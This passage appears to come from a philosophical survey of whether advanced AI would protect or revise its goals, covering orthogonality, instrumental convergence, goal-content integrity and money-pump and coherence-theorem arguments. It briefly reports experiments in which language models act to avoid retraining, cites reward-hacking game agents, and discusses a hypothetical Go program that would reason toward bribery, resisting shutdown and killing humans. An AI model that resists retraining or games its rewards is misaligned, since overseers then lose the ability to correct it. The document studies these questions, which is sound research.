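Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what a goal is. Southan describes a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about. One of his critics thinks a goal is more like a desire, a mechanism that makes a system choose whatever it expects to bring the end about. Such a mechanism would also block a decision to give up the goal, since the system would expect that decision to keep the end from coming about.

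The critics' description is more useful for predicting what a machine will do. A machine that ranks futures by its present goal will protect that goal, whether or not philosophers would call abandoning it irrational. But Southan and his co-authors are right to ask where the protection comes from. A capable agent keeps its goal because of how it evaluates the future, which depends on how people design or train it. In some experiments, language models behave in ways that help them avoid retraining, which suggests that current methods can produce something like this tendency to protect goals.

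### People as a counterexample

Omohundro imagined a superintelligent chess computer whose only goal was to play well, but which was driven to improve itself, defend its utility function and acquire resources. In a case study of his paper, Armstrong, writing with Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, tested his prediction against people, who are the best-known example of general intelligence and do not obviously behave this way. They thought Omohundro had shown that an AI could develop such drives, but that the claim that nearly any AI would develop them needed further assumptions.

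Armstrong and his co-authors argued that if an AI can have any motivation a human can, drives that nearly all AIs share should also appear in people. Yet few people work hard at becoming more rational, some trade mental sharpness for pleasure, and many turn down careers that would give them power. The Puritan John Cotton even warned that learning and wit make a person fitter to serve Satan. Omohundro had cited people who seek self-improvement as evidence for his view, so Armstrong and his co-authors counted those who don't as evidence against it.

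A reader of the case study replied that the theory predicts agents will give up an instrumental good for a final one. Someone who spends her savings on a trip to Tahiti has not shown that money is useless to her. Bostrom also expects an agent to seek intelligence only when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. A young sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its own brain. Becoming cleverer takes a person years of effort, whereas a program might just install an upgrade.

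These replies work well for self-improvement but leave open whether people protect their goals. In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly describe how strongly people hold on to goals they have chosen, and suggest that this saves mental effort, shields the goal from interference and keeps people motivated when rewards are far off. These are benefits of finishing what one has started, and they apply equally to means and final goals, so they give little support to Bostrom's argument, which concerns only final goals.

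Bostrom attributed the drift in people's values to uncertainty about their final goals. Häggström goes further and treats human flexibility as a symptom of confusion. People who cannot see clearly what they ultimately want, if they have final goals at all, try one life goal after another and are easily influenced by others. He suggests that the nearest human equivalent to a paperclip maximiser is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose.

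If this is right, goal opacity weakens the fourth step of the derivation. If Nora is wrong about what she most wants, she can't work out whether she will lose it by leaving medicine. An agent with a clear view of its goals would then resist changing them more than a person would. Häggström assumes that a superintelligent machine would have such a view. A designer could provide it by writing the goal into the machine, but a system that learned its goals might be as confused about them as people are.

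The blogger nostalgebraist asked why an artificial agent should need a fixed outermost goal when people plan well without one. An essay on the website Read the Sequences also observes that people plan very well even though the mind keeps track of its goals in a rather ad hoc way. Planning well therefore doesn't seem to require a single outermost goal.

The best answer is that the derivation doesn't need such a goal either, because it applies to whatever an agent cares about when it has the chance to change. In one thought experiment, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, and he refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die. People rarely face such choices because they can't edit their values directly. A program that could edit itself would face them often, and successfully locking its values once might fix them permanently. Southan would object that Gandhi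 may refuse because he believes murder is wrong, a reason that an agent without moral beliefs would lack.

Another answer is that people will build agents with fixed goals because such agents are useful. A company that puts an AI in charge of a warehouse for a year wants it to do the same job in December as in January. This is a good reason to expect stable goals, but the company also wants to be able to change the job in June, so it has no reason to want an agent that resists such changes.

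*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) sides with nostalgebraist, arguing that instrumental convergence scenarios tend to describe an agent with one overriding goal. It argues that having many values, with the trade-offs, compromises and random choices they require, keeps intelligence adaptive in an unpredictable world, so a superintelligence would not eliminate those values.

The derivation can still apply to an agent with many values. A machine that gives paperclips a weight of 0.7 and thumbtacks a weight of 0.3 has two values but one utility function, and it would protect that function like any other. The derivation fails only if the weights change with circumstances, because the agent then has no single measure for judging a proposed change.

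Such an agent might be vulnerable to money pumps, which would give it some reason to settle on fixed weights. But Armstrong and his co-authors point out that if it wrote its values into a utility function, it might leave some of them out. The resulting maximiser would sacrifice the omitted values for the slightest gain in the others. An agent that understood this might protect what it already cared about by refusing to become a maximiser.

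## Whether general intelligence includes the ability to question one's goals

An agent that judges its options by its current goal will normally keep that goal. But people sometimes ask whether a goal is worth having. Nora asked this about medicine, and nobody would call her less intelligent for it. Some philosophers conclude that a machine with human-like general intelligence would ask the same question, and might stop making paperclips after thinking it through. Others think it could discuss the question better than any person and still keep making paperclips.

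### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examined a standard argument that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. They reconstructed it as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction.

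The second premise is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise, that people would lose control of a superintelligent machine, concerns general intelligence, because Bostrom defines superintelligence as outdoing people at nearly everything. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to given goals.

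| | People would lose control of it | It can have any goal |
|---|---|---|
| General intelligence | Plausible | Doubtful, because it might reject a bad goal |
| Instrumental intelligence | Doubtful, because it might know nothing beyond its task | Plausible |

If the word "intelligence" changes its meaning during the argument, the conclusion does not follow. The word "light" changes its meaning in the same way if we reason that feathers are light and nothing light is dark, so no feathers are dark. Saying that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence doesn't solve the problem, because the orthogonality thesis would then hold for only one part of the machine's intelligence.

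Müller and Cannon use AlphaZero to explain why instrumental intelligence might not be enough for the first premise. AlphaZero plays chess and Go at a superhuman level but threatens nobody, because it has no information about anything except the board. Omohundro's imaginary chess computer becomes dangerous only when its reasoning includes its electricity supply and its opponent's psychology, which are outside its original frame, meaning the set of things it treats as relevant. People step outside a frame easily. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may let the child win so that they both enjoy the game.

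Müller and Cannon also compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They ask why a machine that can widen its frame as the general does would stop before considering whether its goal is a good one. They imagine AlphaGo+++, a superintelligent Go program, and list which thoughts the standard argument allows it to have and which it apparently rules out. The table gives some of them in shortened form.

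| Accessible | Not accessible |
|---|---|
| I can win by bribing my opponent, so I will rob a bank | Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery |
| I cannot win if someone turns me off | Some things are more important than my winning at Go |
| Dominating the world would help me achieve my goals | Dominating the world may cause suffering and violate people's rights |
| I should kill all humans to improve my chances | Killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal |

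They find the line between the two columns arbitrary, but the thoughts on the left are about what would lead to winning, and most of those on the right are about what is worth doing. A purely instrumental program could work out that world domination would make people suffer, and might need to know this to predict resistance, but it might not treat the suffering as a reason against domination. The general is also a weaker example than she seems, because she revises only an instrumental goal when she gives up the battle to win the war, and she never questions the goal of winning the war.

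One could also give the disputed ability a different name. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) reserves "intelligence" for the pursuit of a goal and calls the ability to ask whether the goal is worth pursuing "wisdom". Müller (2022), in a talk outline, answers the question of what makes people so successful with the phrase "normative metacognition". Defining wisdom as separate from intelligence protects the orthogonality thesis, but it leaves open whether a machine that became very good at one would also become good at the other.

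Müller and Cannon think that a capable but purely instrumental system could do great damage if people designed or used it badly, so they do not conclude that AI is safe. They also accept that they may have overlooked a better argument for existential risk.

### Four ways to keep a bad goal

Müller and Cannon describe four ways a generally intelligent agent might fail to replace a bad goal. Häggström responds to each in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*.

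| How the agent might keep acting on its old goal | Häggström's answer |
|---|---|
| It cannot reflect on its goals | Impossible for a superintelligence, which by definition can do whatever people can |
| It can reflect on them but doesn't | Possible. It would often reflect on instrumental goals, but how often it would reflect on final ones is an open question and may depend on its design |
| It reflects but never revises them | Nearly right. It would change its final goal only in special cases, such as a threat from another agent |
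| It revises them but doesn't act on the new ones | Impossible, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve |

The third answer is the most important, and it relies on the derivation of goal-content integrity, in which an agent that wonders whether another goal would be better can judge only by its present goal. The fourth answer is insufficiently argued. Defining a goal as whatever an agent acts to achieve would make akrasia impossible in people too. That definition suits a program that calculates with a utility function, but perhaps not an agent whose motivation can conflict with its judgement.

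Müller and Cannon object to all four possibilities because people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. This refutes the claim that no intelligent agent could do so, but the orthogonality thesis claims only that a highly intelligent agent with a bad goal is possible. To refute it, they would need to show that every sufficiently intelligent agent would give up such a goal. Even if the thesis is true, the danger could be small if nearly all such agents gave up their bad goals.

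### Thinking a thought and believing it

Häggström also finds "accessible" ambiguous. A thought is weakly accessible to an AI if the AI can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the AI can also conclude that it is true. Every thought in the Go example is weakly accessible to a superintelligence, since people can consider them all. But greater intelligence can make a thought less accessible in the strong sense. For example, a more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

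Suppose that AlphaGo+++ measures utility by the number of games it wins, and that it will win 1,000 games whether or not humanity survives. Killing everyone then changes its utility by 1,000 − 1,000 = 0. So killing everyone does not have negative utility in the program's sense of the word, and a clever program will not believe that it does. If utility instead means the world's pleasure minus its suffering, the program might agree that killing everyone has negative utility, but it would have no reason to care, because its goal is to win at Go.

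Häggström sees one promising way around this, which he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order. It has three parts:

- There are objective moral truths (moral realism).
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them (moral cognitivism, in his usage).
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them must act on them (moral internalism).

If all three were true, the paperclip machine could be expected to give up its goal. Häggström is sceptical, but admits that most of his reasoning would then fail. He answers Lindenfors that a machine which switched to preserving ecosystems never really had paperclips as its final goal. He admits that this answer is somewhat circular, because it relies on such stable final goals being possible, which is part of what he is defending.

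The Tall Order would not necessarily save humanity, since objective morality might require maximizing pleasure, which human brains produce inefficiently. Bostrom considered this possibility and suggested devoting almost all of the accessible universe to pleasure while keeping the Milky Way for people.

Müller and Cannon discuss the opposite view, relativism, which holds that no goal is better than any other. Relativism would protect the orthogonality thesis, but they argue that a relativist could call human extinction bad only by their own ethics and could not even discuss the matter with someone who disagreed. Häggström calls this a straw man, noting that he doubts there are objective moral truths yet argues about ethics almost daily.

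Häggström credits Armstrong with a picture that puts these positions on one scale. In symbols, let $R(g)$ be the goal that an agent would have after reflecting on goal $g$. A goal is stable if

$$R(g) = g$$

If orthogonality holds even after reflection, nearly every goal is stable. Under the Tall Order, only one goal is stable, and every sufficiently intelligent agent ends up with it. There could also be a moderate number of stable goals, and agents that start with a goal near one of them would come to adopt it. Designers would then have less choice than the orthogonality thesis suggests, but the goal they first gave an agent would still matter.

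### Understanding morality without caring about it

Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that critics often attack a claim the orthogonality thesis does not make. The thesis separates intelligence from final goals, and moral reasoning is not a final goal. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world without wanting to do what they recommend. It might also be able to reconsider its goal but have no motive to change it.

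Moral internalism seems to close this gap, since, on a strong version, anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. According to a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is) accept or lean towards moral realism, and 41% accept or lean towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% of specialists would favour both. The real share is probably lower, because realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

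Dung replies that internalism is a view about what counts as a moral judgement. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it. Internalists accept that such a person could exist, but say that she isn't sincerely making moral judgements, perhaps because she uses "ought" only to report what other people think. Similarly, if a machine said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply only that it had not made a sincere moral judgement, which Dung calls "not comforting".

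This distinction also limits what evidence from language models can show. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which tests models on dilemmas from science fiction, claims that its data challenge the orthogonality thesis because systems that approach general intelligence naturally acquire common sense. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who stress that language models show a high degree of moral understanding and so rarely exploit badly specified requests. Both are reasons to expect a capable machine to understand what people mean, but they do not show that understanding a better goal would make it abandon its current one.

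Dung thinks that critics need to show that some abilities require particular final goals. The philosopher Peter Railton comes close to this when he suggests, partly from evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths, that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* makes the related claim that the intelligence of evolved minds is "inherently value-laden" because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Neither argument rules out an immoral superintelligence, but if Railton is right, one may be hard to build.

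Dung's evidence on the other side comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. Researchers can choose almost any reward, and the system can become very good at earning it. Some programs that play video games have learned to move in circles indefinitely because this earns points. They are skilled at something pointless, as we would expect if the orthogonality thesis were true. Dung leaves open whether almost any reward could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. The evidence has a further gap, because a system that learns to earn a reward may be pursuing something else that happened to go with it during training.

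People seem to be an exception, since they do revise final goals. Dung suggests that their real final goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. This protects the thesis, but it implies that Nora's love of music and a father's devotion to his daughter are means to satisfying such drives, which is hard to believe. Dung also suggests, more plausibly, that intelligence and final goals may be entangled in people but separate in machines, because training sets a machine's goals by a process that does not depend on its reasoning.

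### Whether flexible goals are a symptom of confusion

Häggström attributes the human exception to people's confusion about their final goals. According to Totschnig, a similar view is held by Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Bostrom, who think evolution left people with a jumble of instincts and social influences and no definite final goal to protect. Häggström's earlier paper, *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), lists "the messy case of human motivations" among four challenges to the framework he uses, which combines orthogonality with instrumental convergence. He found the challenges far from conclusive, but thought they were reason to be cautious about predictions based on the framework.

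If confusion explains why people change their goals, those who know their goals better should change them less. The psychological evidence supports only the premise that people can be confused. Their self-reported motives hardly match the motives in the stories they write, and some people accept and defend choices they never made. But people know fairly well what they weigh in everyday choices, and they tend to lower their targets after failure, which is often a sensible response to new information. These studies mostly concern motives, choices and targets, and they don't track whether people who misjudge their final goals later change them more often.

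Self-knowledge could even lead someone to revise a goal. As long as Nora doesn't notice her wish for admiration, she can't question it. If she notices it and thinks it shallow, she may try to give it up. Häggström could reply that she must have had a deeper goal, such as being a serious musician. But that would be a different explanation, because she now sees both goals clearly.

If people change their goals only because they are confused, then they would also settle on fixed goals if they became much more intelligent. In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong and his co-authors noted that Omohundro's theory depends on assuming either this or that superintelligent machines would have different motivations from many people. They called the position potentially plausible but found no real evidence for it in Omohundro's paper. Confusion probably causes some changes of goal, but there is little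 reason to think it causes all of them.

### When a better understanding changes the goal

Totschnig accepts that a messy psyche explains some changes of goal, but thinks others come from a new understanding of the world. He objects to the argument for goal-content integrity, which he calls the finality argument, because it treats an agent's goal as separate from its beliefs. In his view, both the meaning and the validity of a goal depend on those beliefs.

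His first point concerns meaning. If a machine has turned all paper and all people into paperclip-shaped objects, there is nothing left for them to clip and nobody to use them, so it is unclear whether they are still paperclips. If the machine decides that they would not be, it will stop long before that point. Technical definitions don't remove the problem, because they rely on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. A machine with an old instruction about phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed in, would have to decide whether to give up or to work out what its designers would have wanted if they had known that phlogiston doesn't exist.

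De Blanc's agents faced a similar problem when their model of the world changed. But a machine can work out what "paperclip" means without concluding that paperclips are a poor thing to want. Totschnig replies that nobody could predict how the machine would eventually interpret its goal, so in practice it would be deciding for itself what its goal is. This is a good reason to doubt that designers could control the machine by wording its goal carefully, but a weaker reason to think that the machine would evaluate its goal.

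Totschnig's second point, about the validity of goals, goes further. He argues that a general intelligence would understand that a goal has authority only if some value or principle supports it, and would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid to it. In his view, this holds whether values come from the objective world, from reason, from evolution or from the agent's own will. He concludes that people needn't fear a paperclip machine, but can't hope for an obedient superintelligence either.

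Totschnig assumes in this argument that an agent needs a justification to be motivated. A machine could understand that no value supports making paperclips and keep making them, just as a person can accept that nothing justifies a craving and still have it. Totschnig has not shown that such a machine couldn't exist, though he is entitled to call it unreasonable.

Segerdahl (2022), an ethicist commenting on Totschnig's article, is sceptical of the whole debate. He sees in it a norm that people should project the right human self-image onto future AI, and he questions whether that is a meaningful aim.

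### Dennis on goals, utility functions and values

The computer scientist Louise Dennis replied to Totschnig in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, agreeing that an AI may well change its goals, but for more practical reasons. Researchers who write planning programs often treat a goal as a state that the program either reaches or doesn't, such as having enough paperclips. Such a program need not have any final goal. Even a program with a utility function may not maximise it, because it lacks the time to evaluate every action or prefers a safe option to a risky one with a higher expected value. The finality argument applies less well to these programs, which might sometimes change their utility functions deliberately.

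Dennis also doubts that an agent must be able to change its highest goal to count as fully autonomous. A machine might serve humanity by making paperclips until there are enough, then choose something else useful to make. Totschnig would presumably say that this machine lacks full autonomy because it can't give up serving humanity. But Dennis points out that many people would call it fully autonomous, and that philosophers haven't settled what autonomy means.

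Dennis then asks what could serve as the values that guide a change of goal in a program. One existing design, an ethical governor for autonomous weapons, checks targeting decisions against the laws of war and can veto them. Programmed values usually limit how a system pursues its goals, as they do here, but she sees no reason in principle why they couldn't also give it new ones. If designers could also specify the values accurately and make them permanent, a machine might choose its own goals and still be safe. Totschnig's pessimism about control therefore depends on the assumption that the machine finds its values for itself.

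### Hume's dilemma and reasoning about ends

This dispute goes back to an old question about whether reason alone can motivate action. David Hume, who called reason "the slave of the passions", held that beliefs can show someone how to get what she wants but cannot motivate her without some desire. The reading-group post *Superintelligence 9* discusses the "motivating belief objection", that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover moral facts and be motivated by them. The objection fails if Hume is right, but Bostrom does not rely on Hume. He says that even if some beliefs do motivate, an agent could have other desires strong enough to override them.

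Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, turns Hume's view into a dilemma. If an agent has a reason to change its final goal, the old goal must have failed by some standard the agent accepts, and that standard was its real final goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the agent has learned nothing. So it seems nobody can learn a new final goal by reasoning. Häggström's reply to Lindenfors uses the first half of this dilemma.

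Several philosophers think that people can nevertheless reason about their ends. Aurel Kolnai argued for this in a 1962 essay, "Deliberation Is of Ends". Elijah Millgram describes one form of this reasoning, called specificationism, as filling in ends that are too abstract to act on. Someone who wants to be happy hasn't yet settled what to aim at, and in working out what happiness would be for her, she partly decides what her end is. Henry Richardson argued in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994) that people can also revise their ends to fit better with everything else they believe and care about.

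On this view, the standard for choosing between ends is overall coherence, which Petersen considers substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. Paul Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt gave coherence a mathematical form. Some pairs of thoughts support each other, and some conflict. A supporting pair is satisfied if the person accepts both thoughts or rejects both, and a conflicting pair is satisfied if she accepts one and rejects the other. She looks for the combination with the highest total weight:

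$$W = \sum_{\text{satisfied pairs}} w_{ij}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ measures how strongly thoughts $i$ and $j$ support each other or conflict. Suppose Nora is choosing between a solo career and a quartet. Her enjoyment of the spotlight supports the solo career with a weight of 3. Her memories of happy rehearsals and her dislike of travelling alone each support the quartet with a weight of 2. The two careers conflict with a weight of 5.

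| What she aims at | Now | After a year of solo concerts |
|---|---|---|
| Solo career only | 3 + 5 = 8 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Quartet only | 2 + 2 + 5 = 9 | 2 + 2 + 5 = 9 |
| Both | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 | 5 + 2 + 2 = 9 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

She first chooses the quartet. If a year of solo concerts raises the weight of the spotlight to 5, she will change her mind, even though neither career serves the other and no third goal ranks above them. A follower of Hume could say that a high $W$ was her real goal. But she can't work out what to want from coherence unless she already wants and believes other things, so coherence isn't a goal in the sense that making paperclips is.

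Incoherence can also be a reason to reject a strange goal. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Bostrom replied that such a man could still be excellent at finding ways to achieve his goals. Sharon Street described a similar person, Hortense, who books painful operations for Tuesdays to save money on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when Tuesday comes, so she hires thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen argues that her plans are incoherent, whatever one thinks of her preferences about pain.

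Petersen then argues that a superintelligence might become ethical in this way. Its goal would be too complex for anyone to program in full, so it would have to learn the details by coherence reasoning. It would see its designers' purposes as an earlier stage of its own. Since there is no sharp line between those purposes and other people's, it would end up taking everyone's goals into account. He gave this about a 30% chance.

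But a perfectly coherent agent can still be terrible. Petersen cites Allan Gibbard's example of a coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. Petersen also admits that his argument might not apply to a machine whose only goal is to make one precisely defined kind of paperclip, because it has no vague ends to fill in and no conflicts to resolve. Reasoning about ends is therefore most likely to change the goals of agents that, like people, start with many vague ones.

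### Where an AI's reflection would lead

In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that capable AIs would probably reflect on their goals, but deny that this would bring those goals closer to human ones. They argue that an AI would use its current preferences to choose its future ones, so if its preferences start out alien, they will probably end up alien too.

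They compare this with how people reflect. Evolution shaped people to spread their genes, but people who notice this do not usually decide to spend all their time at sperm or egg donor clinics. They judge by what they already care about, and would rather love a few children. Similarly, an AI that wanted to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall would observe that wanting them leads to more of them, and would approve of that goal. It would fix mistaken predictions because they get in the way of baking, but would not see its goal as a mistake.

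Reflection might remove a trait that designers wanted, such as curiosity. People value curiosity for its own sake, but an AI that had an impulse to explore and didn't value that impulse might replace it with a calculation of which information was worth having.

*Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* treats human goals as changeable. People who regularly drive to the same shop may grow fond of the drive, and some who once didn't care about slavery have come to think that it matters. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the change over slavery seems to be a change in what people ultimately care about. They expect AIs' goals to change in their own strange ways before becoming stable. Small differences early on could have large effects, so this prospect is no more reassuring than an AI that protects one goal from the start.

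The comparison with evolution has limits because developers, unlike evolution, can test a system and retrain it toward a particular result. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that this helps only if developers can instil the right preferences before the AI starts to change itself.

### What each side has to defend

Nearly everyone in this dispute accepts that a superintelligence could think about its goals. They disagree about what would follow, and each position depends on a different premise.

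| Position | Premise it has to defend |
|---|---|
| Müller and Cannon | Any agent general enough to escape human control would judge its final goal and act on the result |
| Häggström | The agent has a definite goal by which it judges all others, and no moral truth would compel it to change |
| Totschnig | A general intelligence can be moved only by goals that it considers valid |
| Dung | A system can acquire very broad abilities with almost any final goal |
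| Yudkowsky and Soares | The preferences that guide an AI's first reflections would differ from human ones in ways that matter |
| Kolnai, Richardson and Millgram | People can have reasons for changing an end that don't come from some higher end |

The last premise is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. If Richardson is right, Nora can have good reasons to rank music above medicine, but a machine with one simple goal may never encounter such reasons. Müller and Cannon's argument requires every sufficiently general agent to reason about its ends and be moved by the answer. The possibility of such reasoning is not enough, and the human evidence does not establish the stronger claim. Häggström's premise is secure for a machine that calculates with a utility function written into it, but much less secure for a system that learned several loosely defined goals in training, because that system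 may have no definite goal to judge by.

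## Whether capable agents must pursue their goals consistently

A system that learns several loosely defined goals in training may have no single ranking of outcomes. Some researchers expect a capable system to develop one anyway, because an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose things it values for nothing in return. The usual example is the money pump.

### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will always pay 1 to exchange what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and 10 in cash, and a trader makes it three offers.

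| Offer | Why the agent accepts | What it then holds | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|
| C in exchange for A | It prefers C to A | C | 9 |
| B in exchange for C | It prefers B to C | B | 8 |
| A in exchange for B | It prefers A to B | A | 7 |

The agent has A again but is 3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the swaps. An agent with a utility function would refuse at least one of them, since no utility function can represent circular preferences.

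Few people, if any, have stable circular preferences, but the argument is about what an agent would lose by having them.

### From money pumps to expected utility

Omohundro and Yudkowsky used cases like this to support a prediction about advanced AI. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out a simple version of the argument and then criticises it. The argument relies on a mathematical result about preferences between prospects. A prospect gives each possible outcome a probability, such as a 0.2 chance of staying dry and a 0.8 chance of getting wet. An agent behaves as if it maximises expected utility if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

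- Completeness: for any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, but not when the chance of C is high enough.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A.

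The argument then runs as follows:

1. An agent that violates any of the axioms is exploitable, meaning that it would accept a series of trades that guarantees a loss.
2. Advanced AI will not be exploitable, because exploitable systems are less competent and developers will work hard to make AI competent.
3. Therefore, advanced AI will satisfy the axioms and behave as if it maximises expected utility.

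Such a machine would not need to contain a utility function or calculate with one. Bales rejects both premises and argues that the conclusion would be uninformative even if it were true.

Bales objects to the first premise because nobody has found a money pump for continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would always choose B over a gamble that carried any risk of C. It will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of C, and also to remove a 0.1% or 0.001% risk. Each payment buys a little safety, so the agent has no guaranteed loss, though its choices may look foolish. Bales adds that an AI designed to promote wellbeing might have preferences like these if it gave infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people.

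One could repair the argument by dropping the continuity axiom from the formal model, though the weaker model might rule out too little behaviour to be useful. Bales takes more seriously the idea of keeping continuity as a simplifying assumption, without claiming that the risk of exploitation would make agents satisfy it.

### Whether training and competition remove inconsistencies

The second premise has more support. Developers try to make their systems capable, keep the ones that work best, and increasingly use AI to improve them further. In the online discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one reader suggested that an agent's general competence is its intelligence multiplied by its coherence. Choices are coherent in this sense if one stable utility function can explain them. The reader argued that developers select for general competence, so incoherent systems will lose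 out in the marketplace and perhaps even earlier, in training.

Bales accepts that this pressure exists but doubts that it would remove every inconsistency. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Democracies can also develop circular preferences as governments change. Either such preferences are rarely exploited in practice, or voting has advantages that outweigh the exploitation.

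A money pump needs a trader who knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and can supply the goods. Someone who wants to take advantage of an AI may find it easier to lie to it, threaten it or use superior knowledge of the stock market, and consistent preferences don't protect the AI against any of these.

Consistency also has drawbacks. The effort spent making a system consistent could instead go into teaching it about finance, for example. Exact maximisation takes too much computation if the agent describes the world in fine detail, and a coarser description leaves things out. An AI with circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, might also object to building a consistent successor, because the successor would have to lack one of those preferences. If it preferred A to C, for instance, it would pay to exchange C for A, which the original AI would consider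 a change for the worse.

Bales concludes that training and competition will probably push AI some way towards maximising expected utility, especially in situations it meets often or where people could easily exploit it. This claim is more plausible than the original premise, but it allows a lot of inconsistency. If a system prefers warehouse layout A to B, B to C, and C to A, but nobody ever offers it the swaps that would exploit this, it loses nothing and there is no pressure to remove the inconsistency.

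### A prediction that excludes nothing

Bales's remaining objection is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. The same objection applied to the claim that every agent has a fixed goal. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and another to swap the carrot for an apple. Its preferences seem circular, but all three trades fit a single utility function that gives the same item different values at different times. The agent may value a banana most at the time of the first swap, a carrot most at the second and an apple most at the third.

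The argument therefore yields predictions only if there are limits on what the utility function can be. Researchers might argue, for example, that an advanced AI will have a simple goal with no limits of time or place, such as winning as many chess games as possible. An agent with that goal would have reason to gather resources and stay in operation. But this prediction would depend mostly on the claim about the goal, which the money pump does not support. Bales suggests that it may be more useful to find out what goals an AI will have than to show that it fits the formula, and he recommends using several models of AI behaviour side by side.

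### What the theorems establish

Many writers on AI safety have claimed that "coherence theorems" prove that an agent is liable to follow a dominated strategy unless it behaves as if it maximises expected utility. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in at least one way the agent cares about and worse in none. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) checked the results these writers cite and found none that proves their claim.

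| Result | What it establishes | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | An agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if it maximises expected utility | Any connection between violating the axioms and losing something |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent will accept bets that guarantee a loss if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability | Any constraint on preferences |
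| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Any constraint on preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for a suitable set of probabilities | A reason to expect complete and transitive preferences, which it assumes |

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022, but Thornley points out that these arguments, unlike theorems, rest on debatable assumptions. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness, so if completeness is doubtful, those three arguments are doubtful too.

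One critic replied with a small theorem. Suppose an agent can name the price it would pay to move from any possible world to any other, and no round trip ever makes it pay money overall. If it would pay to move from a first world to a second and from the second to a third, it would have to receive money to move from the third back to the first. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem, but said that it rules out only circular preferences and doesn't show that the agent maximises expected utility.

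The critic thought Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was too narrow, since people who summarise mathematics in plain English often leave out some of the assumptions. Another reader of *There are no coherence theorems* defended Yudkowsky's looser definition, on which a coherence theorem connects some way of avoiding self-inflicted losses with some kind of consistency. Coherence theorems exist on that definition. But the people who cited them wanted to conclude that advanced AI will behave as if it maximises expected utility, which also requires assuming completeness. Thornley and the critic agreed on this, and the critic added that anyone arguing that AI is dangerous must also explain why it would have goals.

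### Incomplete preferences

Thornley explains that an agent can have incomplete preferences even though it always has to choose something. If someone is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to either pot will make them prefer it. Someone may also have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. In that case their preferences are incomplete, because they neither prefer one option nor are indifferent between the two.

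A trader could try to exploit the gap. The owner of the egg and a dollar might trade both for the album, then trade the album back for the egg. She would end up with the egg but without the dollar, which is worse by her own preferences. However, her preferences don't require her to make either trade.

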